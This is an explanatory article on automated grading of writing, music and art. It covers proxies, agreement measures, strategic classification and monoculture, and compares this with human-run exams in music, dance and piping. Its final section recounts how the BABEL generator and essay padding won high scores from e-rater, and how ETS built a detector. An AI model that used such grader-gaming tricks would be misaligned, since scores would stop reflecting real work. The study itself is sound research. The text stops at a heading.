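# Automated grading of writing, speech, music and art, and whether it makes them more uniform

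## How could a grading machine change the work it grades?

Automated grading uses software to score work that teachers, examiners and judges would otherwise mark. Any program that scores an essay, a spoken answer, a musical performance, a page of handwriting or a picture counts as an automated grader. Essay grading has the longest history. In 1966 the educational psychologist Ellis Page described a system that scored 276 essays by high school students, and its scores correlated at 0.65 with the average human score, as Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (2020). By 2020 software alone was scoring essays for the Pearson Test of English, while the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, another English test, used a machine score alongside a human one.

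When a score helps decide who gets a university place, candidates and their teachers have a reason to find out what raises it. Language testers use the word "washback" for the effect of a test on how people teach, learn and practise. Washback can do good, for instance by getting students to write more often. It could also lead to standardization, a fall in the variety of a practice. The average can change without standardization. For example, a generation of pianists could play faster than their teachers and still differ from one another as much as ever.

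### How developers build an automated grader

Developers first collect hundreds or thousands of works on the same task and ask trained human raters to score them, ideally with two raters for each work. They set aside part of the collection for a later check.

The older method then turns each work into a list of measurable features. Page acknowledged that his features were stand-ins for the true qualities of an essay. He could not program a computer to find those qualities, because nobody understood well enough how readers judged them, so he used features that correlated with them. The ability or quality a test is meant to measure is now called a construct, and a measurable feature that stands in for it is called a proxy. Page used word frequency as a proxy for good word choice, reasoning that a writer who can use many words, including rare ones, is more likely to find the precise one. In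 music, pitch accuracy can serve as a proxy for musicianship. The method is still in use. *ArguLens* (2026), an open-source essay grader, has 31 features, including the number of words, their average length, the share of content words and whether the essay contains both a counterclaim and a rebuttal.

Next comes a formula that links features to scores. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₙfₙ

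Each f is a feature and each b is a weight. The program sets the weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human scores. ETS, which makes the GRE and the TOEFL, still used a variant of this method in its e-rater system in 2020, partly because anyone can see how much each feature added to a score.

Since the 2010s many developers have let a neural network find its own features in the raw text. A common choice is BERT, a language model that developers first train on general text and then adjust on scored essays. The newest graders are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, revise and grade. They need few scored examples or none, though a model adjusted on plenty of scored essays still tends to do better, according to Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*

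Neither change eliminates proxies. In *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025), the linguistic feature that correlated most strongly with essay scores was the number of different words, followed by two other vocabulary counts. If human scores rise with vocabulary counts, a network trained on those scores can learn the same pattern without having an explicit weight for it that a person could read.

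### Agreement, reliability and validity

To check the grader, developers run it on the works they kept back and compare its scores with the human ones. The usual yardstick is quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

O is the share of works that got score i from one grader and j from the other. E is the share expected if both graders gave out their usual mix of scores regardless of the work. Because the weight is the square of the gap between the two scores, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

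Uto examined ASAP, a widely used collection with eight essay questions and between 723 and 1,805 essays for each. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.754 on average. A BERT grader agreed with the raters' combined score at 0.752, and a stronger neural model, tested in a slightly different set-up, reached 0.817. This doesn't show that the stronger model judges essays better than people do, because it was compared with the raters' combined score, which contains less noise than either rater's score alone.

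That noise is what reliability is about. Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same score. In the standard theory each rater's score is a "true" score plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true part:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance if their errors are independent and equally large. Uto used this to estimate that a perfect predictor of true scores would reach about 0.926 on ASAP, which current graders still fall short of. A work's "true" score here is the average it would get from the whole population of raters. Uto points out that training by least squared error amounts to estimating that average, and so the typical rater's opinion.

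Whether the typical rater's opinion is the right one to use is a question of validity, which is how far a score means what its users take it to mean. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, stresses that validity depends on how and where a test is used, so a score might be sound for placing students in a course but not for refusing them admission. Validity is also impossible to assess if the test-makers never state their construct, the quality the test is meant to measure. People can disagree about the construct, too. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which 53 readers, including lawyers, scientists, editors and business executives, sorted student essays by merit without being given a definition of it. The readers fell into five schools of thought, which gave priority to ideas, form, mechanics, wording, or "flavor", which included style, originality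 and sincerity. An average of such readers' judgments may be a compromise that fits none of the five schools' standards.

High agreement with existing scores can be a warning sign, because a grading machine that matches them closely could also reproduce any bias they contain. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) reports 81% accuracy in predicting the scores on one essay question from demographic facts about the writers, without using their text.

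### Why a rare style is hard to score

The same arithmetic explains why a grader may misjudge a style if its training included few examples of it. Suppose a developer trains a grader on 1,000 recordings, 20 of them in a regional style. If the grader misses the human score by two points on each of those 20 and by half a point on each of the other 980, the squared errors add up to 80 for the regional recordings and 245 for the rest. Reducing the half-point misses to 0.4 would lower the total by about 88, more than scoring every regional recording perfectly would. Training therefore favors accuracy on the common style, and the larger errors on the rare style would barely change an agreement figure for the whole collection.

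Sparse data also makes it hard for the program to detect when a proxy's meaning has changed. Repetition, for example, can come from a limited vocabulary or from deliberate parallelism, and one study in Beigman Klebanov and Madnani's survey found that parallelism was associated with better student essays. The two researchers warn that methods built for one language or dialect may fail in another.

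More examples would help with both problems, but they would not remove a prejudice that the human raters share, because it would remain when a developer averaged their scores. Aull reports research in which typical raters undervalued answers in non-standard English that served the same purpose as answers in standard English.

Page anticipated concern about gifted students who are offbeat and original, and answered that they would fare little worse with a computer than with an average human reader. That may well be true of one reading. Over many readings, though, human readers vary in what they fail to appreciate, while a single program can make the same misjudgment about everyone who works in a given style.

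### What a claim of standardization needs

To show that automated graders make a practice more uniform, researchers have to show that the grader scores some features of style higher than others, that people learn this and adapt their work, and that the practice as a whole loses variety as a result. Each of these can be true without the next.

The best evidence that a grader favours a feature comes from changing only that feature in a work and scoring it again. If the score moves by more than expert judges think the change is worth, the grader favours that feature. A correlation between, say, length and score in ordinary essays is weaker evidence, since good writers may also write more. A published formula shows the weight given to each feature, but not whether that weight is deserved.

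Showing that people adapt their work to a grading machine requires evidence of what they believe about it, because they respond to those beliefs, which may be wrong. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) includes such misperceptions in its theory and tests people's responses in user studies. A candidate who believes that long words raise the score will use them whether or not they do. Interviews and coaching materials can reveal these beliefs. The evidence is stronger if the work also changes soon after the machine is introduced, in the features people think it rewards, while other features stay the same.

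To tell whether a grader has reduced variety, one needs to measure variety before and after its introduction, and to have a comparison group without it. Suppose the standard deviation of tempo among entrants to a piano competition falls from 16 to 10 beats per minute after the organisers bring in grading software, while over the same years it falls from 16 to 14 in a similar competition with only human judges. The software then appears to account for a fall of 4, since the other 2 would probably have happened anyway. Without the second competition, one would also blame the software for the effects of other things that make players alike, such as famous recordings and shared teachers. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani similarly argue that testing whether writing software improves students' skills requires a design, such as a randomized trial, that can separate the software's effect from whatever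 else is going on in students' lives.

Two further problems complicate the measurement of variety. Players may converge in examinations but still play as they please elsewhere. Work can also become more alike at one level without doing so at others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) looked at entries to data-science competitions on Kaggle around the release of ChatGPT. Entrants wrote and assembled their code in more similar ways, and rapidly converged on the arbitrary number 42 as the starting value for random draws, but the strategies behind the code did not necessarily narrow. A researcher who counted only surface features would therefore have reported a broader loss of variety than the evidence supported. The study concerns help from AI rather than grading by it, but the same problem applies to measuring the effects of grading.

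### How the shape of the reward affects the spread

A simple model illustrates why adaptation need not reduce variety, though nobody has fitted it to real performers. A performer has a natural style x₀, say a tempo, and chooses a tempo x for the test. Departing from the natural tempo takes effort c(x − x₀)², which is small for small departures and large for large ones. The performer picks the x that gives the highest reward minus effort.

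Suppose first that more is better, and the reward is wx. The performer speeds up until one more beat would cost as much as it earns, which happens when w = 2c(x − x₀), and so

x = x₀ + w/(2c)

Everyone's tempo shifts by the same amount, whatever their natural tempo, so the spread of tempos stays the same.

Now suppose that the grader scores a work by how close it is to a reference sample or norm, which one can call distance-to-standard scoring. With a standard t the reward is −k(x − t)², and the best choice is a compromise between the performer's own tempo and the standard:

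x = (cx₀ + kt)/(c + k), which means that x − t = [c/(c + k)](x₀ − t)

Performers' distances from the standard and from each other all shrink by the factor c/(c + k), where c is how hard it is to change a performance and k is how much the score matters. Performers therefore bunch more tightly when the score matters more relative to the difficulty of changing.

Suppose three players have natural tempos of 60, 80 and 100 beats per minute. If the machine gives higher grades for faster playing and the shift comes to 10, they play at 70, 90 and 110. If it instead grades them on how close they are to a standard of 90, and c equals k, each player moves halfway to 90, so they play at 75, 85 and 95.

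| What earns the score | Tempos | Average | Gap between slowest and fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Faster is better | 70, 90, 110 | 90 | 40 |
| Closeness to 90 | 75, 85, 95 | 85 | 20 |
| All copy one model at 90 | 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 0 |

Rewarding closeness to a standard moves the average by only 5 beats but halves the spread, while rewarding speed moves the average by 10 beats and leaves the spread unchanged. A researcher who tracked only averages would mistake the speed rule for the threat to variety.

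The bottom row shows the limiting case, in which candidates share a template. Some language-test candidates memorise a response and insert a few words from the question. The spread falls to zero in the copied part, and responses vary only in what candidates supply themselves. The loss of variety therefore depends on how much of the response the template fills and how many different templates are in use.

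The result for "more is better" depends on the assumption that everyone finds change equally hard. If the slow player can speed up easily and the fast one cannot, the shifts might be 20, 10 and 5, giving 80, 90 and 105 and a gap of 25. If the shifts are reversed, the gap grows to 55. Many proxies also have a ceiling. If the software stops rewarding speed above 100, the three players end up at 70, 90 and 100, and the reward for "more" begins to act like a standard. Pitch accuracy seems likely to behave this way because it cannot rise above 100%.

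### Strategic classification

The model's central idea, a reward minus a penalty for changing, comes from a field of computer science called strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set it out in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and may alter his own features, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. The paper's opening example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, which predicts success well until parents fill the attic with books nobody reads. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them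 out from the results.

When the grade is pass or fail, Contestant changes the work only if passing is worth the effort, and then only enough to pass. If the pass mark were 90 beats per minute, the player at 100 would keep the same tempo and the player at 80 would speed up to exactly 90. The player at 60 would stay at 60 if speeding up took too much effort. Among many players, no one would be left just below 90, and a cluster would form at 90.

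Researchers in this field also distinguish gaming from improvement. In the usual test, described in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), changing a causal feature changes a person's real qualification, while changing a proxy changes only the score. For example, studying raises a student's ability, but moving to a school where the same student ranks higher does not. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes that real improvement takes more effort per unit than manipulation, so people are tempted to change proxies instead. It also considers applicants who ask an LLM how to respond to a scoring rule. Many people could get similar advice this way.

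Whether people gain real skill is a separate question from whether their work becomes more alike. Singers who all improve their intonation have gained a real skill, but they may sound more alike as a result. Essay writers who pad their work have learned nothing, but their essays may still vary because each writer may pad in a different way.

### What happens when developers retrain the grader

Strategic classification covers one round of the game. Performative prediction covers what happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts and the developer then trains on the changed data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to look creditworthy. The applicants had a linear reward and a quadratic cost, so they all shifted a given feature by the same amount, as the players do when faster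 is better.

Under certain conditions, a grader that is repeatedly retrained settles at a stable point, where it is the best available grader for the work it has itself brought about. The main condition is that people do not react too strongly to small changes in the grading rule. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data there give no reason to doubt the model. It also notes that a model's error can fall either because the model learns the existing data better or because it steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If a grader agrees more with human raters each year, it may be getting better at judging, or the candidates may be getting more predictable.

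The three pianists show how this could hide a loss of variety. Suppose the developer resets the standard after each round to the average of the tempos played. The standard drifts from 90 to 85, then to 82.5, and settles at 80, the players' natural average. It now looks fair, but the players are at 70, 80 and 90, with half their natural spread. More variety is lost if pupils learn from the graded performances, so that one generation's test tempo becomes the next generation's natural one. With c equal to k, the gap between the slowest and fastest players then shrinks from 40 to 20, to 10, to 5.

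### One grader everywhere

A grading machine's effect also depends heavily on how many different graders a performer can choose among. In an algorithmic monoculture, the same algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each user would otherwise have used. Independent evaluators bring different information, and some of it is lost when they all adopt the same tool.

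In the tempo example, a single standard of 80 with c equal to k leads the three players to tempos of 70, 80 and 90. Suppose instead that there are two competitions, with standards of 60 and 100, and the players choose which to enter. The slow player stays at 60 and the fast one at 100, while the middle player moves to 70 or 90. The full gap of 40 between the slow and fast players remains because the two standards differ. Several competing products trained on the same scored collection might therefore offer much less protection than you would expect from their number.

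Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that the alarm about monoculture is exaggerated. Writing mainly about hiring, they grant that a shared algorithm gives everyone "one big target", but point out that when there are many algorithms, a candidate can still pick one and game it. Averaging many algorithms into one may discourage gaming better than leaving them separate. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate over new ones, about whom there is more uncertainty. This objection is more worrying for graded arts, because if an unfamiliar style never scores well, there will be no highly rated examples of it from which a later grader could learn.

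The closest published work to the distance-to-standard case is *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models writers deciding how closely to follow a norm set by a language model. They weigh the rewards of conforming, such as apparent polish, against the distinctiveness they give up. When each writer does what is individually best, all of them conform at least as much as would be best for the group, and any who conform although others value their distinctiveness conform too much. This theorem is about writing with AI and relies on convenient assumptions about costs, but the reasoning also fits the pianists. A player who moves from 60 to 75 considers the discomfort of leaving a natural tempo, but not what listeners lose when nobody plays the piece slowly any more.

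## Did exams and competitions run by people already make practices more uniform?

People were scoring music, dance and essays long before software could. If their exams and contests had already made performers and writers more alike, automated graders would have less variety left to remove, and researchers could easily blame the software for a change that came before it.

### Graded music exams, from Britain to China

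In a graded music exam, a candidate plays for an examiner, earns a certificate for that grade and then prepares for the next. The Associated Board of the Royal Schools of Music (ABRSM), a British exam board, began work in 1890 and by the mid-2010s was examining more than 630,000 candidates a year in 93 countries, according to Zhang's *Industrialized Music Education in China*. Zhang works at the Central Conservatory of Music in Beijing, which copied the British model. It was short of money, and the Chinese government was encouraging universities to earn some of their own. In 1989 the conservatory set up exams in Malaysia and Singapore for the erhu (a two-stringed fiddle), pipa (a lute), guzheng (a zither), yangqin (a dulcimer) and dizi (a bamboo flute). It left Western instruments there to the ABRSM.

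Its first exams in China followed in Beijing in 1993 and covered the piano, violin, flute and cello. A year later it extended them to every province. By the time Zhang wrote, more than 150,000 people a year were taking the conservatory's exams, about 40% of them on Chinese instruments, and over 100 Chinese institutions offered something similar. Zhang reports that passing the exams improves a child's chances of getting into a good school and can help with university entry.

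Candidates get little choice of music. The Central Conservatory fixes the repertoire for each grade. The TENG Company, an arts organisation in Singapore, examines 17 instruments, and its *Examination Structure* requires one set étude and one piece from a list of four. Everyone taking the same guzheng grade therefore has only four possible programmes.

The Central Conservatory's exams reached Canada in 2006. Candidates there must use its textbook up to grade 6, but from grade 7 they may bring a piece from elsewhere. Cui (2023) says in *A History of Chinese Musical Instrument Education in Toronto* that the textbooks helped to "unify" the teaching of Chinese instruments overseas, and that the visiting examiners from Beijing unified the grading. In the late 1970s, one of the Toronto students Cui interviewed learned the erhu from exercises that the teacher wrote out by hand.

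The books also shape the lessons of pupils who don't plan to take the exam. Zheng (2024), in *Navigating Pedagogical Shifts between China and the UK*, interviewed three Chinese schoolteachers who also gave private lessons. All three taught mainly from exam books, although some of their pupils had no exam in view. One dizi teacher "hadn't really thought about" using anything else. A guzheng teacher sometimes offered pop songs as a reward, but found that parents might think the child was playing around rather than learning. Three teachers is a small sample, but the books are common. Zhang counts 79,262 copies of the conservatory's guzheng books sold between 2004 and 2014, and 54,687 of its erhu books.

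### Regional styles and improvisation

Much of the music for dizi and guzheng belongs to a particular region. Zhang writes that in the past a player might specialise in one local style and add a few pieces from others. The exam books contain pieces in many styles because teachers like students to play them all, and Zhang thinks that local style is gradually declining as a result. According to *Guzheng 1-10 grade test performance tips and requirements*, a guide on the Chinese instrument site zgmzyq.cn, a player should have mastered representative pieces from the Shandong, Henan, Chaozhou, Hakka and Zhejiang schools by grade 8.

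This standardization is unusual because it broadens each player's repertoire. If five towns each have their own style of guzheng playing and every player learns all five, the players become more versatile, but the towns begin to sound the same. A researcher would find more variety within each player's repertoire but less between towns. Players might also learn each style less deeply, since someone who learns a single Chaozhou piece for an exam probably won't play it as a Chaozhou specialist would.

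Notation can also narrow a practice. Zheng explains that traditional Chinese scores give only the important notes and performers fill in the rest. They may ornament the melody, which musicians call "adding flowers", or simplify it, so two people can read the same score and play noticeably different tunes. Conservatoire students, however, usually follow the score strictly. Some scholars Zheng cites complain that academic musicians have turned the improvised wind music of Hebei province into fixed notation and reshaped the sound of the erhu to meet Western standards. If an exam book prints one player's ornaments, candidates may well treat them as part of the piece.

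Learners traditionally had little freedom to improvise, though. They copied their teacher's version phrase by phrase and could develop a personal style only after reaching a certain level. One scholar with experience in jazz found that erhu teachers at a Chinese conservatoire still expected students to learn the teachers' versions first. Most exam candidates are learners, so the exams probably took little improvisation away from them. The exams did change the number of versions being copied, since a national exam book could replace the different versions taught by a hundred masters with a single one.

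Exams and competitions run by people do not necessarily make practices more uniform. The exams in the London International Chinese Music Festival's *Chinese Music Grading Exam and Competition Guidelines* use a national series of Chinese grading books, but candidates may play the same pieces in other versions and styles.

Zhang's account carries some weight because it comes from inside the institution that profits from the exams. But Zhang doesn't compare recordings from before and after 1993, and conservatoires were teaching from fixed scores anyway. The evidence supports a plausible mechanism and an informed observer's impression of decline, but it doesn't show how much of that decline the exams caused.

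### Irish step dancing: one version, then several

Irish step dancing offers a better test, because one organisation narrowed the rules of its competitions and later relaxed them. An Coimisiún le Rincí Gaelacha, the Irish Dancing Commission, is the largest body in competitive step dancing. In the 1970s some of its members feared that the traditional solo set dances, each set to a particular tune, were dying out. Foley (2020) recounts in *Steps, Style and Sensing the Difference* that the Commission added four of them to its competitions and its examinations for teachers. It chose one version of each and left out the others.

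Foley knew some of those others at first hand, because in the 1980s she had learned the dances of Jeremiah Molyneaux, the last travelling dancing master of North Kerry, from his surviving pupils. They danced close to the floor in a small space, with loose arms and a softer posture than competition dancers. Around 1985 a teacher told Foley that changing a traditional dance would "disrespect the past and the dancing masters", but Molyneaux's pupils were expected to vary their steps and did so all the time.

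In 2012 the Commission admitted regional versions of the four dances and added three more dances to the list. A teacher who had seen university students perform Molyneaux's repertoire taught his daughter one of Molyneaux's versions of a dance called the Blackbird. She won a competition in Limerick with it, and other teachers soon wanted Molyneaux's dances too. The following year Foley had 40 minutes to teach a Blackbird at a seminar attended by 131 delegates from a dozen countries. Most of the dancers asked to film her so they could get the steps in the right order, but they kept dancing in their trained competition style, and the North Kerry manner was largely missing.

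The new rule therefore brought back variety in the steps much faster than in the way people danced them. Even the variety in steps was limited, because one popular version of each of two Molyneaux dances spread after a single win gave competitors a new model to copy.

Competition also encouraged new work. Teachers devise their own choreography for a separate class of set dances, which many people in the field consider the most difficult. Competition schools trained most of the dancers in *Riverdance*, the stage show that made step dancing a global business in the 1990s. The show set their technique to music with East European rhythms and presented it alongside flamenco and tap. Foley (2012), in *The roots and routes of Irish step dancing*, notes that dancers in the older regional styles had no part in such shows, although they were in demand at festivals and workshops. The competition system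 seems to have pushed the regional styles to the margins while supplying the skills for new choreography and mixed-style shows.

### Highland piping: more notes, familiar tunes

Pipers have competed since 1781, when Falkirk held the first contest. In *It might lead to dancing*, the piper Hamish Moore argues that competitors have since added ornaments that test their technique and give judges something objective to compare. They also added extra parts to old dance tunes. The music slowed down, its rhythms changed, and it moved away from dancing. Moore is partly guessing at the motives. Zhang cites a similar complaint from the Chinese music educator Zhou Shibin, who thinks graded exams produce technical showmanship with little artistic expression.

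In piping, ornament seems to have become more uniform as it increased. A speaker quoted in LBPS's *What makes our music sound Scottish* says that Highland pipers now ornament certain melodic motifs identically, whereas in the 19th century they played them quite differently. Written notation was an influence as well as competition. According to Fairney, the Highland Society of London encouraged it as a quicker way to learn than canntaireachd, the older method of the hereditary piping schools.

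Some changes were made for practical reasons that had little to do with taste. Organisers wanted shorter performances of piobaireachd, the classical repertoire of the pipes, so that more pipers could play to large audiences. *The image of an unchanging art form*, in Bagpipe News, describes how players had more or less stopped repeating the ground, the opening theme, by the early 20th century.

Better figures exist on the choice of tunes. *Statistics Prove the Lack of Modern 2/4 Marches in Today's Competition Repertoire* (Brown, 2022) used a list by the piper and researcher Andrew Bova of marches that won prizes at leading solo contests from 1947 to 2015. Only 74 tunes won a prize in those 69 years, and every tune on Brown's popularity list was more than 50 years old. The contests tripled in size over the period, according to *Competitive solo bagpiping from 1947 to 2015* (2017), while more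 and more pipers complained that the repertoire was stagnating.

The list can't fully prove the claim in Brown's title, because it records only what the winners played, and losing competitors may have tried newer marches. There is no matching list for pipers who don't compete, and they may like the same old tunes. Favourites also changed. "Donald MacLean's Farewell to Oban" was very popular between 1970 and 1990 and then disappeared from the list. *Competitive Scottish bagpipe repertoire from 1947–2015* (Bova, 2020) found fixed canons of tunes in some areas of competition but not in others. *Scottish competition bagpipe performance* (McKerrell, 2005) studied a few of the world's leading pipers and found that they still made individual choices about what to play and how to play it.

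### Essays written to a formula

In American schools the best-known product of testing is the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three paragraphs that make one point each, and a conclusion. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* (2004), an article from an association of educators, describes a teacher who felt that standardized tests obliged her to prescribe a plan:

- The introduction has three sentences. One of the first two restates the question, and the third lists three points in the order in which they will appear.
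- Each of the three middle paragraphs opens with a topic sentence and continues for four or five more sentences. One of them must be a compound sentence, and the last must refer back to the thesis.
- The conclusion restates the thesis and the question.

The article also cites George Hillocks, who found that state writing tests had revived the five-paragraph essay at the expense of authentic expression. Hillocks and another researcher, Mabry, are cited as finding that students come to use scoring guides and sample essays as templates. This happened years before Texas began scoring its tests by computer.

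Human readers can enjoy an unusual essay, but they still encourage a formula, probably partly because they disagree so much when left alone, as the readers in the 1961 study did. A testing agency can't let a student's score depend on who happens to read the essay, so it writes a scoring guide, picks sample essays and trains its readers to apply them. The readers then grade a little like a machine, and teachers have a published standard to aim at.

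The evidence on writing is weaker than the five-paragraph essay's reputation might suggest. The ASCD article argues for a cause, relies on one teacher's account for its detail and reports the research second-hand. The tests may have revived the form, but they didn't invent it. A formula like the teacher's fixes the number and order of points but not their content, so a class could produce 30 essays with the same structure and quite different arguments. The article doesn't compare students' essays, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

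### The case for exams

Exams may narrow what people learn, but they also bring in people who might otherwise learn nothing. Zhang credits the Chinese exam system with spreading music among children, especially in cities, and raising the standard of music education. In Toronto, 167 people took the Central Conservatory's exams in 2019. Candidates there range from schoolchildren to pensioners, and few become professionals. Cui reports that teachers usually recommend the exams because they give students a goal.

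They also help musicians earn a living. Zhang describes conservatory staff and students who take a fast train from Beijing to a private school in Tianjin at weekends and teach six to eight pupils a day. A lesson costs 150 or 200 yuan, and the teacher may keep 70% of it. Without such work, some players of traditional instruments would presumably have to find other work. One professional pipa player who came to Toronto in the late 1970s couldn't make a living from teaching and took a low-paid factory job.

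A place in the exam system may matter even more for a rare instrument. The conservatory's textbooks for the sheng, a mouth organ, sold only 878 copies between 2012 and 2014, but the exam centre still has to provide them. Inclusion in the exams doesn't guarantee that anybody will choose the instrument. In Toronto, 146 of the 167 candidates played the guzheng or the erhu.

A fair judgment of an exam therefore depends on what would have happened without it. A set repertoire is a real loss if the alternative was a dozen thriving local styles, but it may have saved more than it displaced if children would otherwise have taken up the piano or nothing at all. The Irish Dancing Commission believed it was rescuing its four set dances, and perhaps it was. However, Molyneaux's versions survived outside the competitions, thanks to his elderly pupils, a researcher and a university course. UNESCO's principles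 for safeguarding heritage are relevant to this choice, but they can't establish what would have happened.

### What a machine could add

Grading software could spread through these systems quickly, because some exam boards already collect recordings. The Central Conservatory's 2025 exams in Singapore took place entirely by online video, according to NAFA, an arts academy there. The TENG Company's *Chinese Instrumental Music Grading Examinations* (2026) shows that candidates for grades 1 to 8 could choose between a video and a live exam in 2026. A board with 150,000 candidates now needs many examiners, whose tastes will differ a little despite their training, whereas one program could mark every recording in the same way.

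A fixed rule also gives people more reason to work out what earns marks. Pipers already try this with human judges. The pipes|drums editorial *His way or the highway?* describes bands that slow down because they think an influential judge likes slower tempos, and end up sounding unrehearsed. Guessing a judge's taste is a poor use of effort, since the next contest may have a different judge and judges eventually retire. A program applies the same criteria everywhere it is used until its developer changes them.

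Feedback might matter most. Someone preparing for a yearly exam gets one result, sometimes with no explanation. Zheng cites two Chinese piano teachers who described examiners stopping the performance early and giving only a mark. An app could score 50 attempts in an afternoon, so the player could keep whatever raised the score and drop whatever lowered it, without knowing why. In the earlier model of the three pianists, this would reduce the effort of adapting, so their tempos would cluster more closely around the standard.

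Human examiners can, in principle, recognise an exception, but they often fail to. A former music assessor argues in Helping You Harmonise's *On Assessment Systems for the Arts* that exam systems, which exist to be consistent, handle the unexpected badly. Assessors may score an original performance far too high or too low, or ignore what was most interesting about it. But they can also discuss a performance with each other, and an organisation can change its rules. In Limerick in 2012, judges rewarded a version of the Blackbird that the rules had only just allowed. A program trained on the Commission's earlier competitions would have had no examples of that version, and might have marked its unfamiliar steps as mistakes.

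## What do automated essay graders reward?

Essay graders are the easiest automated graders to test because researchers can alter one feature of a text at a time. Older graders rewarded length, rare words and a lack of errors, even when the essay made no sense. In recent tests, LLMs marked down informal and non-native English even when told to ignore style. Some graders also score machine-written essays too generously, but others don't.

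### Length, long words and few errors

Page's proxy for good word choice was the share of an essay's words that were not on a list of common words (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, argues that automated grading had barely moved beyond such proxies fifty years later.

Perelman's main example is ETS's e-rater. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, list some of its features:

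| Quality | What e-rater measured |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage and mechanics | Errors of each kind |
| Style | Repeated or inappropriate words |
| Organisation | Logarithm of the number of discourse units |
| Development | Logarithm of the average length of a discourse unit |
| Word complexity | Average word length |

It also measured how rare the words were, and the weight of each feature differed from one type of task to another.

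Organisation and development are less distinct here than their names suggest. If an essay has N discourse units, which Perelman equates with paragraphs, and they average L words each, then

log N + log L = log(N × L)

and N × L is simply the number of words in the essay. With equal weights, the two features would add up to a measure of length. Because of the logarithm, going from 250 to 500 words would earn as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Perelman reports that Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated grading, ran the Gettysburg Address through several early graders. The speech is 271 words long and got only 2s and 3s.

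This tendency to reward length came at least partly from human graders, since ETS set e-rater's weights to match their scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts in a collection of 24,728 essays by American school students. Students with more to say tend to write more, but length is a poor guide to quality when somebody pads an essay.

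### High scores for nonsense

In 2014 Perelman and three students built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, a program that turned one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One of its essays contained the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". The team built BABEL in four weeks, meeting once a week, and its essays got high scores from all four grading engines the team could access.

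Perelman submitted pairs of BABEL essays to an ETS practice site for the GRE and reports scores for 38 essays. The scores ranged from 4 to 6 on a six-point scale, and 16 essays got a 6. Fourteen of these were between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. Perelman had interleaved paragraphs from two essays to reach that length.

The practice site relied on the machine's score. In the real GRE, a person also scored each essay, and if the two scores did not closely agree, a second person's score replaced the machine's. A BABEL essay would almost certainly have done badly on the real test. BABEL also changed everything about an essay at once, so we can't tell from its scores how much any single feature affected them.

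In a narrower ETS experiment from the same year, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, according to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change, so a candidate who memorised a few impressive words would usually have gained nothing. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, so a candidate who replaced more might have done better. Padding may have been an easier way to raise a score. When Powers and colleagues invited experts to fool an early version of e-rater in 2001, repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough.

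Cahill and colleagues then built a detector for BABEL essays. They generated more than 100,000 of these essays, most of which scored 4 or 5 on the 2014 version of e-rater, and trained a program to distinguish them from genuine essays with similar scores. The program classified all 41,260 essays in the test set correctly. It could separate them by vocabulary because BABEL's words were so rare that its values on that feature did not overlap with those of real essays. The scoring formula could not use this difference because it is a weighted sum, in which an implausibly high value for rare words only raises the total.

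The team then ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had given all but one of those a 1, a 0 or no score. In a high-stakes exam, ETS would send a flagged essay to another human rater.

Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce such text. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and Perelman doubts that the detector would catch them. BABEL's nonsense still scored well on the newer 2016 version of e-rater. About three-quarters of its answers to a test for trainee teachers got a 5.

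Perelman's argument is stronger on incentives. The detector protects an exam from one program but doesn't change the scoring formula, which a coached student would try to exploit. However, the synonym experiment suggests that small tricks raised scores much less than BABEL's top scores imply.

### From formulas to rubrics

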